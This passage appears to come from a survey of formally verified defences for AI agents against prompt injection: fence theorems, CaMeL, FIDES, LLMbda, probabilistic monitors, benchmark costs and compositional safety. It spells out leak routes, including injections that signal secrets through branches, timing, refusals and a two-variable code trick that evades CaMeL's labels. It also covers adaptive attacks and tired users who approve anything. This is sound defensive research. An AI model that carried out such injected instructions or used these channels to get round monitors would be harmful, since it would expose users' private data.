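In one set of examples, the plan itself withdraws the sending tool by calling a lock. The result depends on where the lock comes:

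| Fence | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Whatever was already in memory |
| Early | Lock, read the email | Nothing |

The middle fence can leak private data if the agent kept any from an earlier session, because an injection can send that data before the lock. This risk is easy to miss because the agent reads the new secret only after the lock.

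If an agent works in a loop, the tools it loses in one round have to be restored for the next. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report each day and then a stranger's email, and the orchestrator restores the sending tool when each new report arrives. On the second day, the first day's email is still in the model's context and can make the model send the new report. The loop is safe if the orchestrator clears the context before restoring the tool. The orchestrator must also treat any long-term memory it loads into the fresh context as untrusted.

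The mail assistant sends the summary after reading the mail, so withdrawing the sending tool once the mail has been read would block the task. One of Dongol's examples has a separate sending tool for each recipient, which suggests a way around this. The monitor could withdraw every sending tool except the one that writes to the manager. The theorem would then cover injections that try to write to anyone else, but not an injection that sends the manager something she shouldn't see.

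Dongol gives verdicts for 25 small agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for the other six the answer depends on conditions such as what the outsider can see. Most of the ten secure verdicts each cover only the attack in its own example, so they test the definition and do not estimate how often real defences work. The proofs fill about 31,600 lines in Isabelle, a program that checks every logical step. An AI coding tool helped write them, but Isabelle would reject a faulty proof from any source. Isabelle cannot check whether the definitions describe a real agent.

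### Leaks through branches, timing and refusals

Some of the 25 agents use the dual-model design. In these agents, an injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but that may be enough to leak private data. In one case, the plan gives the quarantined model the user's private notes and an outsider's email, asks it to write a reply, and sends that reply to the outsider. An injection in the email makes the model quote the notes in its reply.

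Labels prevent this because a reply that draws on private notes is itself labelled private, and the monitor blocks it. Dongol proves that this version is secure however the quarantined model behaves. But the monitor also blocks every legitimate reply for the same reason, so the agent is secure only because it never sends anything.

The leak returns with a small change to the plan, which now uses the answer to choose between sending two fixed messages, "1" or "0". Neither message contains anything private, so both pass the label check. But an injection can make the quarantined model answer 1 exactly when the notes contain a certain fact, so the outsider learns from the digit whether they do. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this channel by labeling values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol does not model that mode.

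Approval checks can leak private data through timing. Suppose the user approves the exact text of a reply before the agent sends it, and an injected instruction makes the model try to send a private value immediately. If the value differs from the approved text, the monitor blocks the call and the planned reply goes out a step later. If they match, the monitor allows the call, which uses up the approval. The recipient gets the same single message either way, but it arrives one step earlier if the two match, so an outsider who can time messages precisely learns whether they do.

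Approving the use of a tool without fixing the text is much worse than approving the exact text. An injected call can use up the approval by sending any private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply that the user wanted. A limit of one message per task fails in the same way if the injected message is sent first. The limit works when the plan sends its own message before reading anything untrusted.

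Refusals can also reveal secrets. In another case, an injection makes the agent try to call an internal tool that only some users' settings allow. The outsider cannot see the tool's effects, but an error message that mentions the refused tool reveals the setting. The same agent is secure if the outsider cannot see refusals.

Even the number of messages can carry information. An injection might fetch a permitted newsletter if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page if it isn't, so that the number of requests an outsider sees differs by one depending on the secret. The definition behind the fence theorem misses this leak because it compares only runs with matching patterns of reads and messages, but the version that tracks timing does detect it.

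### LLMbda: a language with the labels built in

These examples suggest that labels should follow decisions as well as data, but it is easy to get this wrong. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, describe a gap in CaMeL. Its interpreter blocks a program that emails an outsider only if the user's bank balance is above a threshold, because the condition depends on a secret. But an attacker can route the decision through two variables, roughly like this:

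```
rich = True
tmp  = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
if rich: send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

When the balance is high, `tmp` becomes false and the program skips the line that would change `rich`. The interpreter raises a variable's label only when it runs an assignment, so `rich` stays true and public, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. The outsider can therefore tell whether the balance is high by whether the email arrives.

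CaMeL also reruns failed plans from a loop outside its interpreter, where nothing tracks labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret. An attacker who learns the outcome of one attempt gains at most one bit of information about the secret, but could extract all of it over repeated attempts.

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language that builds every program out of functions. The additions include commands to send text to a model, receive its answer, copy a conversation for temporary use, and clear a conversation. A programmer can write the dual-model design in a few lines that copy the conversation, clear the copy, ask a question about the untrusted text there, and return only the answer. A model's answer may be code for the interpreter to run.

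Every value and conversation has a label. The interpreter also keeps a label for its current position in the program, which records what influenced the decision to reach it. If that decision depended on a secret, the interpreter stops with an error before adding anything to a public conversation. Marking the conversation secret at that point would still leak information, because the conversation would stay public in a run that skipped the branch, and an outsider could infer the secret from what was missing.

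The main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs that are partly random and may not finish. Take two starting points that differ only in things an observer may not see. Let μ and ν give the probability of each result that the observer might see from each start. The theorem guarantees a single list of probabilities, ω, such that

μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result, and ω adds up to at most 1.

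For example, suppose a program answers "yes" 50% of the time and "no" 40% of the time with one secret, answers "yes" 40% and "no" 50% with another, and fails to finish in the remaining 10% of runs. The theorem permits this difference because setting both answers in ω to 50% covers both cases. If the program always finished and answered 60–40 with one secret and 40–60 with the other, ω would need to add up to 120%, which the theorem rules out. For programs that always finish, the two sets of probabilities must be identical.

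Otherwise, the statistical distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences) is at most the average chance of not finishing. In the permitted example, the distance is 10%, which is exactly the limit. Stopping because of a policy error counts as not finishing, so a secret may still affect whether a run succeeds.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during the run, and holds whatever a hostile answer contains. It is broader than the proof for FIDES, which covers a single agent loop. But the theorem is a form of noninterference, so it does not allow the calendar assistant's reply unless the program declassifies the calendar.

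Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing untrusted data cannot weaken the protection of secrets, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. Endorsement can still let an agent act on bad data. The proof works for either half of the label, so a matching declassification command would not weaken the trust guarantee.

The proofs are written in Lean, a program that checks every step. They also cover the interpreter that calls the model, and show that if the model's answers follow the probabilities the theory assigns to them, the interpreter's results do too. This avoids a common problem, in which researchers prove something about a design and then run different code.

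An agent written in LLMbda resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The two failures don't necessarily contradict the theorems, because a model writes the agent's plans before the run begins and may endorse untrusted data in them. Garby and colleagues warn that overusing endorsement could let injections through.

### When a check is itself uncertain

The proofs so far assume that the monitor knows whether a document is secret. In practice, a company may rely on a classifier that estimates the chance that a file contains personal data, or on a redaction tool that sometimes misses a name. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely a rule violation could be when such components make mistakes.

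A simple monitor turns each estimate into a yes or no. Suppose it rates one message as 45% likely to contain secrets and another as 25% likely. With a cut-off of 50%, it treats both as harmless and lets the agent send a text based on them. But the chance that at least one contains secrets is about 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70%.

In a longer example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and sends the combination to a supplier. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The supplier receives sensitive data if B is sensitive, or if A is sensitive and the redaction fails. If these events are independent, the probability is

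0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But these events may not be independent. The tool might fail only on files like A, in which case the chance that A is sensitive and the redaction fails rises from 0.09 to 0.1. That failure might also never happen when file B is sensitive, so the two risks add up to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks any message with a risk of 0.3 or more would block this one under the worst-case calculation but allow it under the calculation that assumes independence.

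When a system runs the same check twice, assuming that the errors are independent can greatly understate the risk. If a redaction tool misses a name 10% of the time, that assumption gives a 1% chance that two passes both miss it. But a tool that missed the name once will probably miss it again, so the risk may still be 10%.

To find the exact worst case, a program has to consider all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false for n facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts, which makes the calculation fast enough to run before a tool call. They prove that the resulting estimate is never lower than the true worst case. So if the estimate is below the company's limit, the actual risk is too, as long as the starting probabilities are right.

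In recorded agent runs on shell-command tasks with a 50% limit, the method blocked every violation and nothing else, while a calculation that assumed independence missed about 30% of the violations. The test favours the worst-case method because it defined a violation by the exact worst-case risk. It also used randomly generated error rates and left out the more complex runs. The results therefore show that the approximation is accurate on short runs, but they do not show that real detectors would be reliable.

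The starting probabilities are the weakest part. An engineer can test a redaction tool on sample documents and calculate an upper limit for its failure rate. After 100 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 3%. But the method assumes that attackers cannot affect how often the tool fails. A detector that misses 3% of ordinary documents might miss nearly all of those written to fool it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest using only trusted inputs or robust tools, but leave open whether real tools are robust enough.

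Long runs are also difficult to monitor. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that the result contains sensitive data is 64% if the files are independent, and as high as 100% if they are not. A monitor that uses the worst-case figure would then block almost everything unless someone specified how the risks are related. Someone also has to describe in advance how each tool moves data, which is often impossible when an agent writes and runs its own scripts.

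### What the proofs take for granted

All these guarantees depend on a trusted base, which includes the labels. If someone marks a stranger's email as trusted, the monitor will not raise a fence when the agent reads it. Dongol notes that a calendar is not a trusted source if outsiders can send invitations to it.

The interpreter and the monitor must also control everything the agent does. Untrusted text must not reach the model until the monitor has allowed the read, and no tool may run unless the monitor allows it. An agent that uses an ordinary web browser outside the monitor's control breaks this assumption. If the software issues several calls in parallel, it must submit them to the monitor one at a time.

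The fence theorem requires an honest planner because it uses the plan as the standard for acceptable disclosure. If the planning model writes a plan that mails the user's passwords to a stranger, the reference agent mails them too, and the actual agent still counts as secure. Costa and colleagues likewise treat the model and its instructions as trusted. The main LLMbda theorem assumes less, because the labels confine secrets whatever code the model writes. Relative security in this form does not apply to an agent whose model chooses each call as it goes, because there is no fixed plan to serve as a reference.

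The guarantee for FIDES does not cover timing or the size of network packets. Dongol covers timing in some results but excludes tools whose replies depend on the request. For example, an outsider who runs a search engine could read the agent's query and tailor the results to it. Systems of several interacting agents are also excluded, and they can fail in additional ways.

Perhaps the most important exclusion is harm that leaks no secrets, such as when an injection deletes the user's files or pays a false invoice without revealing any. Relative security does not count such harm as a failure, and neither do noninterference and explicit secrecy when they cover only confidentiality. Preventing it requires separate rules about which actions untrusted text may influence, such as the trusted-action policy in FIDES.

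None of the three definitions requires the agent to be useful. A monitor that denies every tool call satisfies them all, because the outsider never sees anything. Under relative security, the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same abilities, so comparing them does not show that the user's task failed. A separate test is needed to check whether the agent still finishes its work.

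## What the restrictions cost in finished tasks and human approvals

AgentDojo measures how much work an agent finishes as well as how often planted text hijacks it. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack account. Its 97 user tasks include making reservations, sending messages and paying bills. Separate injection tasks describe what an attacker wants, such as a security code from the user's mail.

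Costa and colleagues paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting. For each pair, they planted text in data the agent would read, and they wrote the text as if the attacker knew which tools the agent had. AgentDojo's programs then checked whether the agent had achieved the user's goal, the attacker's goal, or both.

With GPT-4o and no policies, 152 attacks succeeded against a plain agent loop and 21 against FIDES. With policies on, none succeeded against either. The policies therefore provided the security, and hiding untrusted text in variables mainly affected how much work the agent could still do.

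AgentDojo's programs counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies on, all in Slack, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and did not accept them as real. They excluded cases where a policy had blocked the call, where the policy allowed the action (such as a Slack message without a link), and where the planted text changed only the wording of an answer. The last exclusion is debatable, because the changed wording might give the user a false summary.

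### The price in completed tasks

The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when nobody was attacking. The last column is the simple average of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Plain agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
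| FIDES, policies off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 60.6 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 50.0% of tasks, while a plain agent under the same policies completed 41.9%. They describe this as 8% more tasks, but the difference is about 8 percentage points. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, the advantage was 16 points.

The FIDES paper also reports that, with policies off, the system's extra machinery reduces task completion by 6.3% with o1. With GPT-4o, the reduction was 23.7 points.

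A company that wants to protect an existing agent would instead compare an unprotected plain agent to FIDES with its policies on. With GPT-4o, switching to FIDES lowers task completion from 84.3% to 50.0%. The gap is smaller during an attack because planted text diverts the unprotected agent from its tasks. It then completes 72.0% of tasks, while FIDES with policies still completes about 50%.

The policies are meant to block some of the lost tasks. In banking, for example, an agent that has read a file of payment instructions may no longer carry them out. Other failures came from GPT-4o's mistakes. In one Slack task, the model requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, and the list brought untrusted text into its context.

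Travel is the exception in the table because many of its tools may run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks. The policies therefore didn't lower the plain agent's completion rate there, while GPT-4o had trouble using FIDES's variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

GPT-4o and o1 both date from 2024, and later results for CaMeL are mixed. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens.

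Li, Wang and colleagues, who built PACE, retested CaMeL with 2026 models and found a larger loss. With gpt-5.6-luna, CaMeL completed 57.0% of tasks, compared with 73.8% for the undefended agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it completed 60.0%, compared with 75.7%.

Their attack figures are harder to interpret. They report that 36.1% of the most effective group of attacks succeeded against CaMeL with gpt-5.6-luna, although CaMeL's developers reported no successful attacks within the threats they considered. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, they found that attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time against FIDES and 4.8% of the time with no defence. FIDES's policies can only refuse calls, so the re-run probably used different labels, policies or scoring. They were also testing rivals to their own system.

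### Counting approvals as well as tasks

Critics of deterministic defences point to losses like these, which Kolluri and colleagues at Microsoft put at up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo. In February 2026, the group replied that the usual comparison with an undefended agent is unfair. That agent sends messages and makes payments without asking, as if a user had approved every action in advance, while the protected agent has to finish without any approvals because a refused call is final in the benchmark.

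Real products often ask. GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, for example, makes read-only calls on its own but needs the user's approval for others. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count how often an agent needs a person. Let n be the number of tasks and vᵢ the number of times that a person has to step in during task i. Their two measures are

HITL load = the sum of vᵢ over all completed tasks,

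TCR@k = (number of completed tasks with vᵢ ≤ k) / n.

HITL stands for "human in the loop" and TCR for "task completion rate". TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes alone, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited human help. The usual comparison is between a protected agent's TCR@0 and an undefended agent's TCR@∞.

In the earlier example of an untrusted email with a ten-item to-do list, each item might need a consequential action. In that case, if the agent opens the email without endorsement, the user has to approve all ten actions, so the task adds 10 to the load and counts towards TCR@10 but not TCR@9. If the user endorses the email first, the task adds 1 to the load and counts towards TCR@1.

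Endorsement doesn't reduce the number of questions if only one item needs a consequential action, and it adds an unnecessary one if none does. The agent has to decide whether to ask for endorsement before it knows what the email contains.

### PRUDENTIA

Kolluri and colleagues built the agent PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. FIDES doesn't show its planning model the policies, so the model may open a variable it doesn't need and lose access to the tools required to finish the task. PRUDENTIA shows the planning model which policy applies to each tool and how the model's own context is labelled. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the contents and which calls it will make next.

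In one run, the user asked for a summary of her appointments and for a password reset link. PRUDENTIA only had to show her the answer, so it opened the untrusted text without asking for endorsement and finished without help. Her mailbox also contained a message about the password from a similar-sounding AOL address, so the model had to pick the right link.

The table compares PRUDENTIA with FIDES and with a plain agent that asks before every consequential action. Each cell gives the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without help, followed by the total number of interventions on completed tasks.

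| Model | Plain agent | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% / 59.4 | 50.3% / 7.8 | 42.5% / 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 24.3% / 48.2 | 50.1% / 18.8 | 59.1% / 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.8% / 48.6 | 53.2% / 36.8 | 59.4% / 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.1% / 52.0 | 57.1% / 41.3 | 72.7% / 7.3 |

Kolluri and colleagues highlight the results with the two small reasoning models. PRUDENTIA's rate of completing tasks without help was up to 9 percentage points higher than FIDES's, and FIDES needed up to 1.9 times as many interventions. The differences were larger with GPT-5, at 15.6 points and 5.7 times as many interventions. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES on both measures, so planning around the policies seems to need a capable model.

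With GPT-5, the plain agent completed 72.3% of tasks when it could ask for unlimited approvals, and PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% without any approvals. The restrictions therefore no longer reduced how many tasks were finished on this benchmark. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so current models may do better.

The measure of interventions somewhat understates how often users would have to intervene with all these agents, because it leaves out failed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent kept requesting calls that the policies refused, and a real user would have seen at least some of those requests before giving up. An agent could also reduce its measured interventions by failing every task that needs approval, so the measure is meaningful only alongside the completion rate.

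PRUDENTIA also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, a task cost between 3.9 and 6.3 cents on average, depending on the setting, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for a plain agent with labels. On banking tasks with o4-mini, PRUDENTIA took 7.9 turns instead of 2.6. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost or the number of turns.

### WASP

WASP tests web-browsing agents on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. The user asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, and the attacker plants text in a forum post or a GitLab issue. The 84 test cases combine two user tasks, 21 attacker goals and two ways of presenting each goal. Kolluri and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever it diverted the agent from the user's task, even if it did not achieve the attacker's goal.

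PRUDENTIA replaced everything site users had written with variables but left the buttons and text boxes visible to the planning model. No attack succeeded with any of the four models tested, and no task needed human approval. Attacks on the plain agent succeeded in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases. The plain agent needed an average of 1.0 to 3.7 approvals per task.

PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the plain agent in every comparison, because the planted text never reached the model doing the work. With o1 on GitLab, for example, completion rose from 62.5% to 85.4%. But the tasks suit this design unusually well, because an agent doesn't need to read what anyone else wrote to upvote a post or add a comment the user dictated. WASP therefore doesn't test the tasks that are hardest for labelled agents.

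### The person who approves

All the approval figures assume an attentive user. A program counted the requests, and no people took part. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people who see frequent security prompts begin to approve them without much thought. They cite earlier studies of the problem but do not measure how often it happens with AI agents.

The assumption matters because a policy's guarantee holds only if refused calls stay refused. If the orchestrator passes a refused call to a tired user who approves it, the attack succeeds as if there were no policy. TCR@0 measures what an agent can do with the guarantee intact, while results for larger k also depend on the user's judgement.

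Labels can at least reduce the number of approval requests. With GPT-5, the plain agent needed 52 interventions on the tasks it completed, while PRUDENTIA needed about 7. People who see fewer requests may read them more carefully, but this needs testing with real users. The wording of a request also matters, because an attacker may be able to influence the information it shows. Kolluri and colleagues suggest displaying the labels and the origin of the data in each request, but they leave the design of this interface to future work.

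Fewer approvals also give people fewer chances to catch ordinary mistakes. If the agent picks the wrong Anna from a trusted address book, the labels will not stop the message. A user who had to approve every outgoing email might have noticed the mistake. Kolluri and colleagues say that labels can replace approvals for security, but not for catching mistakes like this.

### When the owner would have agreed

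A defence can also block a disclosure that the owner of the data would have allowed. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* with FLOWSEAL, a system that checks whatever an assistant writes or shares. Their attackers were people who dealt with the assistant and tried to obtain someone else's private information without using prompt injection.

FLOWSEAL labels records by owner and determines outside the assistant's model when a check is necessary. A separate model call then compares the proposed text with the protected records. Across eight attacks, 0% to 3.3% of the sensitive items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FLOWSEAL, compared with 75.9% with the best of five defences based on prompts or model judgements, but that defence leaked up to 54.7% of the items in one attack.

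The harmless tasks required no private information, so their results left out much of the work that the restrictions prevent. In another test, someone made a legitimate request for private records, and the owner was ready to agree if asked. The assistant delivered only 32.7% of the records with FLOWSEAL, compared with between 61.0% and 85.6% with the four other defences tested. Part of the reason is that the assistant with FLOWSEAL asked for consent less often, an average of 0.71 times per run compared with about once.

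FLOWSEAL depends on a model to check content, so it gives a weaker assurance than a policy based only on labels. The researchers replaced the checker with a fixed rule for unknown recipients. When the rule blocked everything, 1.3% of items leaked in one attack and the assistant completed no harmless tasks. When it allowed everything, the assistant completed 79.4% of tasks but leaked 24.9% of items. Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES.

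### Tasks that change along the way

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo makes defences look more useful than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. Costa and colleagues' broader category of data-dependent tasks includes more of AgentDojo's tasks. AgentDojo also contains few helpful instructions from outsiders, so a defence can ignore them all and lose little. On a real shopping site, the agent may need to follow an instruction such as "please log in first".

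AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, which it pairs with attacks to make 560 test cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each task requires the agent to adapt its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction that it finds while working.

The results below are percentages. All the agents used GPT-4o except Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

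| Defence | Method | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters tool results | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard | Filters tool results | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist | 55.0 | 53.4 | 9.0 |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan that a validator can adjust | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
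| Progent | Limits tools with rules that a model writes | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan as a program | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL's score of zero fits its design, since a program written in advance cannot follow instructions that the agent discovers later. But the design may not fully explain the score, because *AutoDojo* (2026), which also used AgentDyn, classifies 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified. Missing policies or other set-up problems may have contributed. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each setting.

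Li, Wen and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents often stopped to ask and never finished. This instruction recreates the comparison that Kolluri and colleagues object to, between an undefended agent that acts freely and protected agents that cannot ask for help. AgentDyn did not test FIDES or PRUDENTIA, so it does not show how well endorsement would work on these tasks.

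### Trained models and filters

Meta SecAlign has the best balance in the table. It is trained to follow the user's request and ignore instructions in outside data, so nobody has to write labels or policies for each tool. Li, Wen and colleagues consider it a more practical candidate for deployment than the other defences.

However, the benefit of the training is hard to isolate. Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Meta SecAlign started from, completed only 10.0% of tasks, and 11.9% of attacks on it succeeded. An agent that completes so few of its own tasks may also be unable to carry out an attacker's, which would make the original model look safer than it is. Attacks on Meta SecAlign also succeeded more often here than on AgentDojo, where the rate was 1.9%.

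Filters can reduce task completion even when they catch the attack. PromptGuard2 discards an entire tool result when it detects an injection, including any information the agent needs, and completion falls from 60.0% to 20.8% under attack. PIGuard often misclassifies helpful instructions as malicious, so the agent completes few tasks even without an attack.

Neither approach guarantees that the next attack will fail, and an attacker can often try again. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates are lower, so some targets probably resist repeated attempts.

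Newer models may resist prompt injection better. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as a model from four months earlier. Such a reduction means fewer attacks succeed, but it does not limit what a successful attack can do.

Published success rates can also be misleading if the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues describe a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences, including trained models and filters, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Attackers who adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Narisetty and colleagues note that most of the published results for CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems also come from fixed sets of attacks. The proofs for FIDES hold whatever text the attacker writes, but an adaptive attacker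 could still look for a wrong label, a harmful action that the policies allow, or a user who will endorse anything.

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which restricts an agent's actions from outside the model, on part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly weak model. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, perhaps because it was less persuasive to the agent. The share of tasks completed fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers, who work for a company developing its own agent security tools, have not yet tested attacks that use only the actions Progent permits.

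## Why checked parts do not guarantee a safe whole

Suppose an electricity company runs an assistant made of two components. The first reads customer records to help staff with enquiries but cannot contact anyone outside the company. The second sends emails to repair contractors but cannot access customer records. An auditor who examines each component alone will find that neither can leak a customer's details.

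But both components keep working notes in the same store. After a power cut, the first saves a note that a customer at a certain address depends on a home ventilator. The second searches the store for notes about the power cut and copies what it finds into an email to a contractor. The customer's medical details have left the company, although neither component exceeded its permissions. No attacker was involved, and each audit covered only half of the route the details took.

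The reader labels described earlier would prevent this, as long as the store saves them with the text. The note and then the email inherit the record's list of permitted readers, and the runtime monitor blocks the email because the contractor is not on the list.

One component that drops labels can undo this. If the store saves only plain text, the note comes back without its label, and the monitor has to rely on a default. If the default treats unlabelled output as public, as Microsoft's does, the email goes out. If the default lets nobody read unlabelled data, the monitor blocks the email, and someone will probably investigate why the contractors have stopped receiving notices.

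Private data often passes through internal channels like this store. *AgentLeak* (2026), a privacy benchmark for systems of several agents, covers 4,979 runs with five production models in healthcare, finance, legal and corporate settings. It reports privacy violation rates of 57.8% in shared memory and messages between agents and 27.2% in final outputs. A violation inside the system has not necessarily exposed the data to an outsider. But a company that audits only final outputs would miss it, and the next component to read the store might pass the data on.

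### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns this kind of failure into a theorem. A capability is anything the system can do, such as reading records or sending email. A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in S also gains every capability in T. For the electricity company, one rule would be

({read records, use the store, send email}, {leak records}).

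In an ordinary graph, an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to provide the second. Here no single capability is enough, so Spera uses a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several capabilities at once.

Let A be the capabilities that someone gives a component. Its closure, cl(A), is everything the component can reach by applying the rules until they add nothing new. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F. The theorem states that there are sets A and B for which

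A is safe and B is safe, but A ∪ B is unsafe.

One example proves that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Take two harmless capabilities, u₁ and u₂, a forbidden one, f, and the rule ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), which means that a system with both u₁ and u₂ can reach f. A component with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but the two components together can. At the electricity company, the first component can read records but not send email, and the second can send email but not read records, so together they meet the rule's requirements.

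Checking the combined system is fast once someone has written down the rules. A program gives each rule a counter, which starts at the number of capabilities the rule needs. Whenever the system gains a capability, the program subtracts one from the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the system gains the capabilities that rule produces, and the program processes them in the same way. In the example, the counter starts at 3. Either component alone brings it down to 1, and the two together bring it to 0. With n capabilities, m rules and at most k requirements per rule, the check takes time proportional to n + mk.

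A company that often adds components could list the minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe combinations of capabilities that become safe if any one capability is removed. A system is unsafe exactly when its capabilities include one of these sets. The list can be very long. If a leak requires a reader, a store and a sender, and the company has two of each, the list has eight entries. With two options for each of ten requirements, the list has 1,024.

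A program can check whether a given set belongs on the list by computing the closure of the whole set, then computing it again with each member left out in turn. The set belongs on the list if the whole set reaches something forbidden and none of the smaller sets does. This check takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Spera states that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method is known, but this appears to be wrong.

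The paper's own example contradicts another of its theorems, under which a capability adds less to a system's reach the more capabilities the system already has. In the example, u₂ adds only itself to an empty system but adds both itself and f to a system that has u₁. Neither mistake affects the main theorem.

The check must cover everything a component can reach, including capabilities that nobody gave it directly. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (Spera, 2026), shows how easy this is to get wrong. It describes a phone company whose billing agent and payment agent are supposedly safe alone but unsafe together, because combining billing history with payment details allows a forbidden bulk export of accounts.

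Under the paper's own rules, however, the billing agent is already unsafe. It can classify a request and look up a customer, and those two capabilities together give it payment details. It also has the billing history, so it can reach the export without help. The paper's check missed this because it looked for payment details only among the capabilities the agent started with.

### How much follows for real systems

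Spera found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of 900 multi-tool runs from two public benchmarks (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). Most of these requirements are probably harmless, so the 42.6% is not a rate of unsafe behaviour. In Spera's example of a travel agent, finding the best price requires the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search, and nobody would want to forbid the result.

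The figure is also preliminary. An automatic rule identified the joint requirements in ToolBench, and people checked only a tenth of those runs. Spera planned to repeat the study on two more benchmarks but had no results yet. He works for Minerva CQ, and according to the paper, a provisional patent covers its methods.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. He presents the theorem as a precise version of the problem for AI agents. He also claims that the failure cannot occur in an ordinary graph, where each arrow starts from a single capability. That claim is true only if the arrows are fixed in advance and each component contributes only starting points.

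Real components can add their own arrows. In the electricity company, the first component adds an arrow from the records to the store, and the second adds one from the store to the contractor. Together they form a complete path from the records to the contractor, although neither arrow has a joint requirement. A company therefore cannot rule out such leaks by showing that its system has no joint requirements.

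The model also cannot represent a safeguard. It assumes that a system keeps every capability it gains, so removing a component can never make the system unsafe, whereas in practice removing the runtime monitor would. It also cannot represent a monitor that withdraws tools after an agent reads untrusted text, as in Dongol's fence theorem.

The theorem shows only that separate verdicts of "safe" are not enough to prove a whole system safe. Engineers can get further by proving something more specific about each part. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a guarantee that holds as long as the guarantees of the components around it hold. For example, the guarantees might be that the first component labels every note, the store returns each note with its label, and the monitor checks every outgoing email against the labels. Together, these guarantees imply that no record leaves without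 permission. LLMbda achieves something similar, since its theorem also covers any program made by joining two others.

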